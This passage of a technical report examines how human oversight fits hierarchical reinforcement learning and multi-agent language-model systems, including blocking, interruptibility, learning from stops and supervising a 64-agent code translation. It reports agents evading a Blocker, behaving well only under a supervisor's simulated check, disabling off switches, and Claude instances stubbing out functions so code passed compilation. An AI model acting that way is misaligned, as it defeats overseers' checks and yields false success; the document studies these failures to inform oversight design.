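Le and colleagues compare the cost of this procedure with that of ordinary DAgger. Let $H_{hi}$ be the largest number of subtasks in an episode and $H_{lo}$ the largest number of steps in a subtask. A check costs 1, because the expert only has to look at the final state, and labelling costs as much as the number of items to label. Apart from the overall check in every episode, which both methods need, the ratio of the proven cost limits is at most

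$$\frac{H_{hi} + H_{hi} + H_{lo}}{H_{hi}H_{lo}}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the subtask labels, the outcome checks and the action labels for one failed subtask. The ratio is 30/100, or 30%, for ten subtasks of ten steps, and 3% for a hundred subtasks of a hundred steps. The proof assumes that the expert's policy is one of a finite number that the learner considers, and that the learner discards every policy that makes a mistake. It also compares upper bounds, so the actual saving may differ.

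Le and colleagues tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms, with lava to avoid and a target to reach within 100 steps. The subtasks were to go to the next room in one of four directions or, in the last room, to go to the target. They made 1,000 mazes for training and another 1,000 for testing. The success rate approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes, and the agent needed only a fraction of the single-action labels that ordinary DAgger used. It used most of those labels early on. Once it could get from room to room, it mainly needed labels showing which room to go to next.

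However, a planning algorithm supplied the labels instead of a human expert, and the effort per label was an assumption. The experiment therefore shows that the method needs fewer labels, but not how much of a person's time it saves.

In a second version, the expert gives no action labels. The low-level policies learn by Q-learning from pseudo-rewards: 1 for success, −1 for any other ending and a small penalty for each step before the end. The agent uses its experience of a subtask only if the expert agrees with the choice of that subtask and all earlier ones. This version needed more subtask labels than the first because Q-learning was slower and more episodes failed the overall check.

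Le and colleagues tested their method on the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must go to the bottom of a staircase, fetch a key, return to the staircase and open a door. This takes over 200 actions, and learners without a hierarchy often score zero. Of 100 runs, each limited to 4 million frames, 89 learned the first two subtasks and 81 learned the first three. Almost half did not finish learning the fourth. h-DQN uses a similar hierarchy, but its high-level policy learns from rewards, as its low-level policies do, instead of from an expert. It was given only the first two subtasks and never mastered fetching the key. Le and colleagues explain that h-DQN often chose the wrong subtask and then trained its low-level policies on the useless experience that followed.

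This comparison shows the value of expert advice about subtasks, but it doesn't measure how many labels were saved. The person also had unusually little work to do, because the right order of subtasks never changes. They only had to supply that order once, along with a simple detector for each subtask, and a program could do the rest.

### Checking every action

Le and colleagues' expert looks at a run after it has finished, which is too late if the agent can do serious damage during training. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between the agent and its environment. At every step, the person sees the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.

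The experiments used three Atari games, each with one outcome chosen to count as a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

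With blocking, the agents had no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. An agent that was heavily penalized but never blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after mastering the game, the agent proposed a catastrophic move about once in 80 episodes, but it stopped when the researchers switched off learning and any randomness in the policy. Penalties therefore can't replace blocking, and the block has to stay in place after training.

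Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise the danger because the position looked so different from its training examples. Spending twenty minutes correcting labels and then retraining reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

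The main obstacle is the time a person has to spend. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{human} \times \rho \times N_{cat},$$

where $t_{human}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{cat}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, this gives $0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120$, or about 4.4 hours. But $\rho$ was low only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes all the time. For an agent that already mostly avoids them, $\rho$ would be around 100,000, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days. They estimate that preventing falls throughout *Montezuma's Revenge* would take at least a year of watching.

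One suggestion is to let the person take a break while the agent is in familiar territory and call them back when the agent is about to enter a new room. The person would then check the agent at each boundary instead of checking every action. This is safe only if the rule for calling the person back never misses a new danger.

### A taxi that asks first

The taxi task can show what it takes to build such checks into a MAXQ hierarchy. The routine and calculations below were worked out for this report from Dietterich's definitions and do not come from a published experiment.

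A designer can add a subtask Ask($t$), which shows the overseer the proposed destination $t$ and ends when they answer. The answer has to become part of the state, because a MAXQ subtask has no memory of its own. Navigate($t$) is then available only when the state records approval for square $t$.

Asking has to be a rule, because an agent with a choice would learn not to ask. Each question takes at least one step, which reduces the score by 1, and an answer brings no reward. With one question for each of the two drives, a delivery scores at least 2 less.

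A refusal also has to remain in force. Otherwise, the taxi has good reason to ask again. If the person gives in one time in five, the taxi needs five questions on average, which reduce its reward by 5, while a delivery adds 20. So the state must record the refusal, and both Ask($t$) and Navigate($t$) must be unavailable for the rest of the episode. If this leaves the taxi with no allowed action, the subtask and Root must end as well.

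A stop button can set a "stopped" marker in the state, and Root can terminate when the marker is set. If subtasks inherit their parents' termination conditions, as in Dietterich's corridor maze, pressing the button ends Navigate, Put and Root together. Otherwise, the taxi would finish its drive before stopping.

### The pseudo-reward for a stop

The designer has to decide whether a stop counts as success or failure. For example, in Navigate on a larger grid, each move earns −1 without discounting, and the target is ten moves away. The direct route passes a junction after five moves, where the overseer stops the taxi 20% of the time. A detour of 14 moves avoids the junction. The overseer always stops the taxi at another square, which is two moves in the wrong direction and 12 moves from the target.

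| Pseudo-reward for a stop | Direct route | Detour | Square with a certain stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 (failure) | −29 | **−14** | −102 |
| 0 (success) | −9 | −14 | **−2** |
| value of the rest of the drive | **−10** | −14 | −14 |

With a pseudo-reward of −100, the taxi learns to avoid the overseer. In general, let the direct route take $n$ moves, with a probability $p$ of being stopped after $m$ of them, and let $K$ be the pseudo-reward for a stop. The taxi prefers a detour of $k$ extra moves whenever

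$$k < p\,\bigl(-K-(n-m)\bigr).$$

Here the expected loss is $0.2 \times 95 = 19$, so the taxi will drive up to 18 extra moves to avoid a junction where it is stopped one time in five. With a pseudo-reward of 0, the taxi seeks out a stop because it avoids the rest of the drive.

In the bottom row, the pseudo-reward equals what the taxi would have scored by driving on, which is −5 at the junction and −12 at the square with the certain stop. Every route then scores the same as it would if nobody stopped the taxi, so the taxi takes the direct route. No fixed number has this effect everywhere, because the remaining distance depends on where the stop happens. The designer doesn't have to supply these values, because MAXQ-Q already estimates the value of continuing from every state and can update Navigate as if the subtask had not ended.

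That solves the problem for Navigate but not for the levels above it. A stopped taxi loses the 20 points of task reward for the delivery. In the standard task, Put has no other way to deliver the passenger. But a taxi that can choose between passengers, as in Marthi and colleagues' experiment, would learn to prefer those whose trips the overseer rarely stops. Whether the designer wants this depends on the reason for the stops. The taxi should learn from a stop made because the trip is dangerous, but not from one made because the overseer needs the road clear for an hour.

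### Stops that don't affect what the agent learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies the second case. Its example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in is more important and earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot therefore gets less reward for working outside and may learn to stay in and sort boxes, although nobody meant to change its task.

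"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) models an interruption as a policy that temporarily replaces the agent's own, much like an option that someone else starts. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during learning, its own policy approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Q-learning has this property because its update uses the value of the best next action, even if the interruption made the agent take a different one. Sarsa, a closely related method, instead uses $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually took in the next state $s'$, so it learns values that include the effects of interruptions.

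Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$ to show how interruptions can change what Sarsa learns. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. Returning from the second state also gives a reward of 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to return for a reward of 0. Without interruptions, moving back and forth is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving to the second state is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted. Their modified version, "Safe Sarsa", draws the next action $a'$ for the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that the interruption imposed. They prove that it is safely interruptible.

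The proofs require that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. A stop that always works could prevent this. If the overseer stops the taxi every time it reaches the junction, the taxi never learns what lies beyond. In the scheme, pressing the button therefore interrupts the agent only with some probability, which rises towards 1 as learning goes on. An early press may fail, which may be acceptable if the robot might get wet, but hardly if it might injure someone.

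A stop that ends the episode, like the taxi's, is also different from an interruption after which the task continues. If the learner records the stop as an ordinary ending with nothing to follow, even Q-learning learns to avoid or seek it, as in the first two rows of the table. The learner in the bottom row does neither because its update uses the best continuation instead of what really happened, as Q-learning's does in their proof.

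In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to other ways of changing an agent's actions. They find that a learner's response to interventions depends on which equation it solves. A learner ignores interventions if its equation treats the actions it chooses as the actions it takes. A learner that searches for the policy with the highest observed reward adapts to interventions in any way that increases that reward.

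One of their tests resembles an approval step. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose. The averages in the last column follow from these rules.

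| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Safe Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (searches for the highest reward) | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy passes the check by behaving well in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in the reward where the supervisor can no longer anticipate it. The supervisor catches Q-learning and Safe Sarsa every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may be the best choice because the supervisor can tell from their failures that something is wrong with the reward.

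In another test, where the agent could disable its own off switch, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa left the switch alone, while Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. But ignoring interventions also led Q-learning and Safe Sarsa to drink whisky that made their later actions partly random, while the other two didn't drink it. To avoid both problems, the designer would have to record the effects of the whisky as part of the environment and those of the switch as a change to the agent's actions.

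### Learning from being stopped

Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is right. An agent that learns nothing from being stopped will keep doing whatever made the overseer stop it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each stop as evidence of what the observer dislikes, as when a passenger ends a ride in a self-driving car because it is uncomfortable.

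In their model, the termination Markov decision process, each action $a$ in state $s$ has a cost $c(s,a)$ that the agent can't see. The costs add up over the episode, and the probability that the observer ends it at step $h$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t) - b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in Yan and Lipton's model of comparisons, and the constant $b$ expresses the observer's patience. With $b = 4$, the risk at each step is about 2% if nothing bad has happened and 50% once the costs add up to 4. Good behaviour can have a negative cost and make up for earlier mistakes.

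The agent estimates the costs that best explain when the observer did and didn't stop it. Every step without a stop is also evidence, so each episode provides many data points. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that point in the episode. Learning is slow when the observer stops the agent almost at once or hardly ever, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop.

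For larger problems, the method trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't avoid things merely because it has little evidence about them. The estimated chance that the observer will let the agent continue also serves as the agent's discount factor, so distant rewards count for less if the observer will probably end the episode first.

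They tested this in a driving game with a five-lane road, where the agent earns rewards for overtaking. Five people watched recorded drives and ended them when they felt "continual discomfort", which gave 512 examples. A model trained on these examples then played the part of the observer. The average rewards, not counting any penalties, were:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| ignoring stops | 4.9 |
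| fixed penalty for each stop | 7.4 |
| learned costs | 8.3 |
| learned costs, also subtracted from the reward | 11.8 |

The agent earned more reward when it estimated what led to a stop than when it received a fixed penalty. But the reward is for overtaking, and the agent gets more of it by keeping the episode going. The table doesn't show whether a real passenger would have been more comfortable.

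Tennenholtz and colleagues treat avoiding stops and earning reward as the same aim, since an agent that continues for longer can earn more. That is reasonable if the observer sees everything that matters. If the observer can't see into one lane, dangerous driving there leads to fewer stops, and the agent will learn that it loses little reward by driving dangerously there. The agent can't tell from stops alone whether it is driving better or the observer is missing its dangerous driving.

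### What boundary checks miss

Checks before and after a subtask miss what happens during it. In Le and colleagues' procedure, a robot that knocks someone over on the way to the elevator still passes, because the expert checks only whether it arrived. A Blocker could check each action within a subtask while a person approves the subtasks themselves. But Saunders and colleagues limited their tests to catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In Pong, by contrast, a player often loses a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent that sort of harm, the overseer would have to foresee it when approving the subtask.

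The success test can also be wrong. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the detector for each subtask counted it as complete when at least 30% of the pixels in a small box on the screen had changed. This worked well enough for one room of the game, but anything else that changed those pixels would also have counted as success. Le and colleagues also had to end each episode at the first lost life. Otherwise, the agent could have picked up the key and then died on purpose to return to the start without walking back.

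Checking only at subtask boundaries can still take too much time. If a subtask has 100 actions and an overseer needs 0.8 seconds to check each one, as in Pong, checking them all takes 80 seconds. A single 8-second check at the boundary saves 90% of that time. But in six of the 100 *Montezuma's Revenge* runs, the agent needed more than 20,000 rounds of subtask labels. At 8 seconds each, those would take over 44 hours for one room. The designer can reduce the work by using fewer, longer subtasks, but then each approval covers more actions that the overseer doesn't see.

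*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studies people who use language-model agents as daily assistants. The model proposes a plan with main steps and smaller steps below them, and the user can adjust the boundaries by editing the plan, for instance by splitting a step in two. The user also takes part while the agent carries out the plan, one main step at a time. For each step, the model predicts a specific action with all its details and then executes it. The point between prediction and execution matters for approval because a plan may list only "pay the electricity bill", while the amount and the account appear only once the model has filled in the action.

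## Subtasks, rewards and endings in language-model agents

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, a single model works through its own plan. Other systems divide the work among several instances of a model. An orchestrator splits up the task and writes instructions, and subagents carry them out, each with its own working memory. The parts correspond roughly to those of a MAXQ hierarchy:

| In a MAXQ hierarchy | In a language-model system |
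|---|---|
| high-level policy | the orchestrator |
| subtask | an instruction from the orchestrator to a subagent |
| low-level policy | the subagent |
| termination condition | the subagent reports that it is done, or runs out of steps |
| goal condition | a test of the result, if there is one |
| pseudo-reward | an extra reward during training, if there is any training |

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that can work this way. Its orchestrator has one tool for creating a subagent, with a name and role description, and another for giving it a task. The subagent returns a single message when it is done. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, a "swarm" can have up to 100 subagents and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps.

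### Subtasks written in words

In one of the Kimi Team's examples, a user wants a web page about a complete playthrough of a video game, recorded in 32 videos totalling 24 hours. The orchestrator creates 32 subagents and gives each a video to analyse and a file name for the result. Once all the files exist, it reads them and creates nine more subagents to cut out short clips.

Checking that a file exists is much easier than checking that the analysis in it is right. The orchestrator hasn't watched the videos, so it can't easily tell a careful list of scenes from an invented one. A program could always evaluate Dietterich's goal conditions, even though they were sometimes wrong. An instruction such as "find the key moments" has no test that a program can run unless someone adds one.

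The orchestrator can also give the wrong instruction. In the same example, it planned a 30-second clip of one battle but told the subagent to make a ten-second one. The subagent cut a ten-second clip and reported success, which was correct given its instruction. The error is minor here, but it is the same kind of mistake as a badly written goal condition in MAXQ.

Subtasks also end differently. Navigate ends when the taxi is on the target square, regardless of the taxi's policy. A subagent ends its subtask by sending a message, so a mistaken assessment can end the subtask before the work is finished. In this respect, a subagent is closer to an option with a learned termination function.

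The orchestrator then receives the message but not the steps that led to it. The Kimi Team considers this an advantage because the orchestrator's memory doesn't fill up with search results and failed attempts. But those steps might have shown that the subagent gave up on a source or guessed a number.

The largest difference is that many of these hierarchies use no reinforcement learning at the top level. A developer prompts a general-purpose model to act as an orchestrator and delegate tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) examines several industrial systems, and of these, only K2.5's developer has explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The public material on K2.5 isn't enough to reproduce that training.

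### Training an orchestrator with frozen subagents

The Kimi Team's method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and the orchestrator treats their messages as observations, much like the results of a web search.

The team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is that it is hard to tell how well each subagent worked from whether the final answer is correct. The second is that training both levels together is unstable. Freezing the subagents avoids the problem that HIRO solved by correcting its old records.

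Freezing the subagents prevents them from learning to write the kind of report this orchestrator needs. The orchestrator also learns to delegate to these particular subagents, and might have to delegate differently to better ones. It did have to adapt during training, because the team started with small subagents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

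$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

$r_{\text{perf}}$ is the task reward, which depends on whether the final solution is correct and how good it is. The other two are there to prevent specific failures:

- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never finds out how well delegation could work.
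- $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. It is meant to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates lots of subagents without dividing the work in any useful way.

The second extra reward is needed largely because the first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, whether or not they help. This gives it an incentive to create unnecessary ones, just as Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist had an incentive to ride in circles.

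### What the extra rewards change

During training, K2.5 makes several attempts at each problem. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average, then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, they all get a task reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from that reward.

The following numbers are invented to show what the extra rewards do here. Suppose creating subagents earns 0.2, and completed subtasks earn up to another 0.2. Four attempts at a hard question all give the wrong answer:

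| Attempt | Extra reward | Compared with the average of 0.225 |
|---|---|---|
| works alone | 0 | −0.225 |
| ten subagents, none finishes | 0.2 | −0.025 |
| ten subagents, half finish | 0.3 | +0.075 |
| ten subagents, all finish | 0.4 | +0.175 |

The orchestrator learns to delegate, and to delegate tasks that its subagents can complete, before it has answered a single question correctly.

The same rewards can also favour the worse method. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the orchestrator is right half the time when it works alone but only 30% of the time with a swarm. If the swarm completes all its subtasks, these rewards add 0.4, so it averages $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, against 0.5 for working alone. The Kimi Team therefore reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. By the end only the task reward counts, so in this example the swarm averages 0.3 and working alone still averages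 0.5.

MAXQ always keeps pseudo-rewards out of the parent's estimates. PARL adds rewards for the subagents' success directly to the orchestrator's objective, which Dietterich would have called contamination. The Kimi Team accepts this early in training and removes those rewards later.

Gradual removal has no guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. It makes the final objective correct, but an orchestrator that has learned to delegate everything may by then rarely try working alone, which is the reverse of serial collapse.

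Much also depends on what counts as a completed subtask. A subagent can nearly always complete a trivial one, so while $\lambda_2$ is above zero, the orchestrator can earn reward by assigning easy work. The task reward discourages this only on problems where easy subtasks lead to worse answers.

### Counting only the slowest subagent

The Kimi Team also limits how long a run may take. It divides the run into $T$ stages, in each of which the orchestrator either uses a tool or launches a group of subagents. The length of the run in "critical steps" is

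$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right),$$

where $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts.

Suppose the task is to read 30 documents at three steps each. An agent working alone needs 90 steps, while an orchestrator that launches 30 subagents at once finishes in $1 + 3 = 4$. If one document takes 40 steps instead, the orchestrator finishes in 41, and it can shorten this only by splitting the long document, not the other 29.

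This measure's formula neither rewards nor penalises an idle subagent in an existing group, because such a subagent adds no critical steps. Discouraging idle subagents therefore requires $r_{\text{finish}}$, although *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes the measure as penalising fake parallelism.

The formula also assumes that the orchestrator waits for the whole group. While it waits, it can't react to changes, just as Put can't in the fickle taxi task. Step limits bound the wait. On one test the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, and on another the limits were 100 and 50. A subagent that reaches its limit may stop before finishing its subtask, so it matters that the reward is for completed subtasks and not for ended ones.

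The team also encouraged delegation by writing training problems that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel. During training, both its accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose.

### Results of the swarm

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. BrowseComp consists of research questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch requires collecting many items from many sources. Moonshot designed the third test, a collection of large tasks, to favor splitting up the work.

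| Test | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| in-house tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. Many subagents work at once, so the shorter time does not necessarily mean less computation.

Much of the swarm's 17.8-point improvement on BrowseComp may come from not running out of memory. A single agent that discards its history whenever its memory fills up scores 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. However, the team reports that the swarm needs far fewer critical steps than this agent.

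All of these comparisons are between the complete swarm and a single agent, so they can't separate the effect of the two extra rewards from the effect of having subagents at all. A comparison with a swarm that has the same subagents but an orchestrator trained only on the task reward would be more informative.

### Rewards between the start and the final answer

An agent that works alone can also receive rewards before the end of a task. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early example for language models, applies hierarchical reinforcement learning to tasks that take many turns. One learner estimates the value of whole messages, and another uses those estimates to learn which words to choose within each message. The upper level evaluates messages but does not delegate work, so *ArCHer* has no orchestrator in the later sense.

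*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is about agents that use websites. These agents, whether they run on proprietary or open models, perform much worse as tasks get longer. The paper argues that reinforcement learning suits long tasks especially well when the agent receives frequent feedback for reaching milestones.

If the task is to order a particular lamp, the milestones might be finding it, putting it in the basket and paying. Rewarding each milestone gives an attempt that puts the lamp in the basket but doesn't pay a higher score than one that never leaves the home page, whereas both would score zero if only the outcome were rewarded.

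Milestone rewards have the same problems as the progress rewards described earlier. Even if the agent can earn each reward only once, it may do better by stopping early. Suppose a successful payment earns a reward of 1, an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and each of its ten steps carries a penalty of 0.05. The expected reward is 0.3 and the total penalty is 0.5, so the agent does best to leave the lamp in the basket. The final reward would have to exceed about 1.67 to make paying worthwhile.

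The Kimi Team reports a case of agents learning to stop too soon. Long answers cost money, so developers often train models to solve problems within a limited number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The team found that models trained under rigid limits often couldn't make good use of more tokens when they later had them, and still cut their reasoning short on hard problems.

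Its solution, called Toggle, alternates between two training phases at regular intervals. In one, the model may use as many tokens as the system permits. In the other, a correct answer earns nothing if it exceeds the token limit for its problem, which comes from the lengths of the model's own correct answers at the start of training. This limit applies only to problems the model already solves often enough.

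In tests on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle shortened answers by 25–30% with hardly any loss in performance. The model also rechecked the same result less often. The team considers these repeated checks redundant, and they probably are for problems the model solves reliably. They may be worth the extra tokens when nobody else checks the agent's work.

### How often agents stop too early or too late

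Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs by seven systems in which several agents work together. The tasks were mainly programming and mathematics. They first read 150 records closely to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and then had a language model label the whole collection. Four of the 14 concern endings and checks:

| Failure | Share of all failures found |
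|---|---|
| agents don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| agents stop too early | 6.2% |
| checks are missing or incomplete | 8.2% |
| checks are carried out incorrectly | 9.1% |

Together they make up 35.9% of the failures. These are shares of failures, not runs, so they don't mean that 6.2% of runs ended too early. The most common single failure was repeating steps, at 15.7%, and some of that repetition may also come from not knowing when to stop.

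In Dietterich's terms, the first two rows are unintended terminations, and the last two are faulty goal conditions. But the counts don't show that pseudo-rewards caused these failures. The systems were mostly general-purpose models such as GPT-4o with prompts that assigned them roles, and nobody had trained those teams with rewards for subtasks. An agent can stop too early because its instructions are vague, because it has lost track of the conversation, or because it relies on another agent's mistaken report.

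The percentages also depend on the sample. Three of the seven systems supplied about 83% of the records. AppWorld, where Cemri and colleagues saw frequent premature endings, supplied only 30 records. They suggest that its lack of a fixed workflow makes it less obvious when to stop. In a comparison with human experts, the labelling model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and 17% of the labels it gave were wrong. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail in different proportions.

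ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents playing its executives and programmers. The agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, without changing the underlying model, the success rate rose by 9.4%.

In another run, ChatDev wrote a chess program that didn't work properly but passed ChatDev's review, because the review never tested it against the rules of chess. Many checking agents only looked at whether the code compiled or still contained notes about unfinished work, even though their prompts asked for a thorough review. Adding a step that compared the result with the purpose of the whole task raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6%. Systems with explicit checkers generally had fewer failures, but still failed often.

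*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) extends the list to teams that learn how to organise themselves. It also describes "illusory coordination", and repeats its measurements over three training runs to check that the pattern isn't an accident of one run.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. These agents have no shared conversation to lose, but some still end a task too early, for example by filing a result while a request for information is unanswered. Other failures arise only because the agents are separate, such as two parties ending up with contradictory records.

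### Supervising sixty-four agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 instances of Claude at a time to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised the work. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet public.

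The work took 11 days and about 50 loops, or "workflows", most of which repeatedly assigned the same kind of subtask. These subtasks included translating each of the 1,448 Zig files, fixing compiler errors and making failing tests pass. This resembles one of Parr and Russell's abstract machines more than a trained orchestrator, because a written procedure determined what came next. Claude wrote the loops, and Sumner had it change them when something went wrong.

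Each piece of work usually went through the same steps:

1. One instance wrote or corrected some code.
2. At least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. They saw the change but none of the author's reasoning.
3. Another instance applied their corrections.

Sumner separated the roles because the author of code is biased towards getting it accepted, and he thinks this applies to Claude as much as to people. In one case, the reviewers found code that the compiler had accepted but that released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

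Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all of them. The full run still went wrong within about two minutes, because several instances were working in the same copy of the project and used commands that set aside or deleted one another's changes. He banned those commands and divided the instances among four separate copies. This problem can't occur in the taxi task, where the agent runs only one subtask at a time.

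A later mistake is a clear case of unintended termination. The subtask was to get each part of the program to compile, and about 16,000 errors prevented this. Some instances replaced the functions that caused errors with versions that did nothing. The code then compiled, which met the subtask's test for success even though the functions no longer worked. These instances also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

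The instances recorded 695 changes in the busiest hour, about one every five seconds, so no person could have checked each result. Sumner instead read samples of the output, checked whether the reviewers were catching real differences between the old code and the new, and corrected the procedure when he found a recurring mistake.

The final test was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without changes. It makes over a million checks on each of the main platforms. Sumner accepted the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he checked that the tests were really running, since a skipped test also produces no failures. He also compared much of the old and new code himself and tried a number of commands.

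The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from the kind of placeholder the reviewers were supposed to reject. An instance had set a storage size to 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but no later phase did. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Another fault appeared only in the version for users, because Rust leaves out certain checks that it keeps in the version for developers, and one of those checks contained a necessary instruction.

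Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June 2026. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his installed copy, which contained a Bun version number newer than the latest official release. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

His subtasks were unusually easy to check because the old program showed what the new one had to do and the test suite existed before the work began. In the Kimi Team's example of the 32 game videos, there was no earlier list of scenes to check against, so someone would have had to watch the videos to find out whether the subagents had finished their work as they reported.
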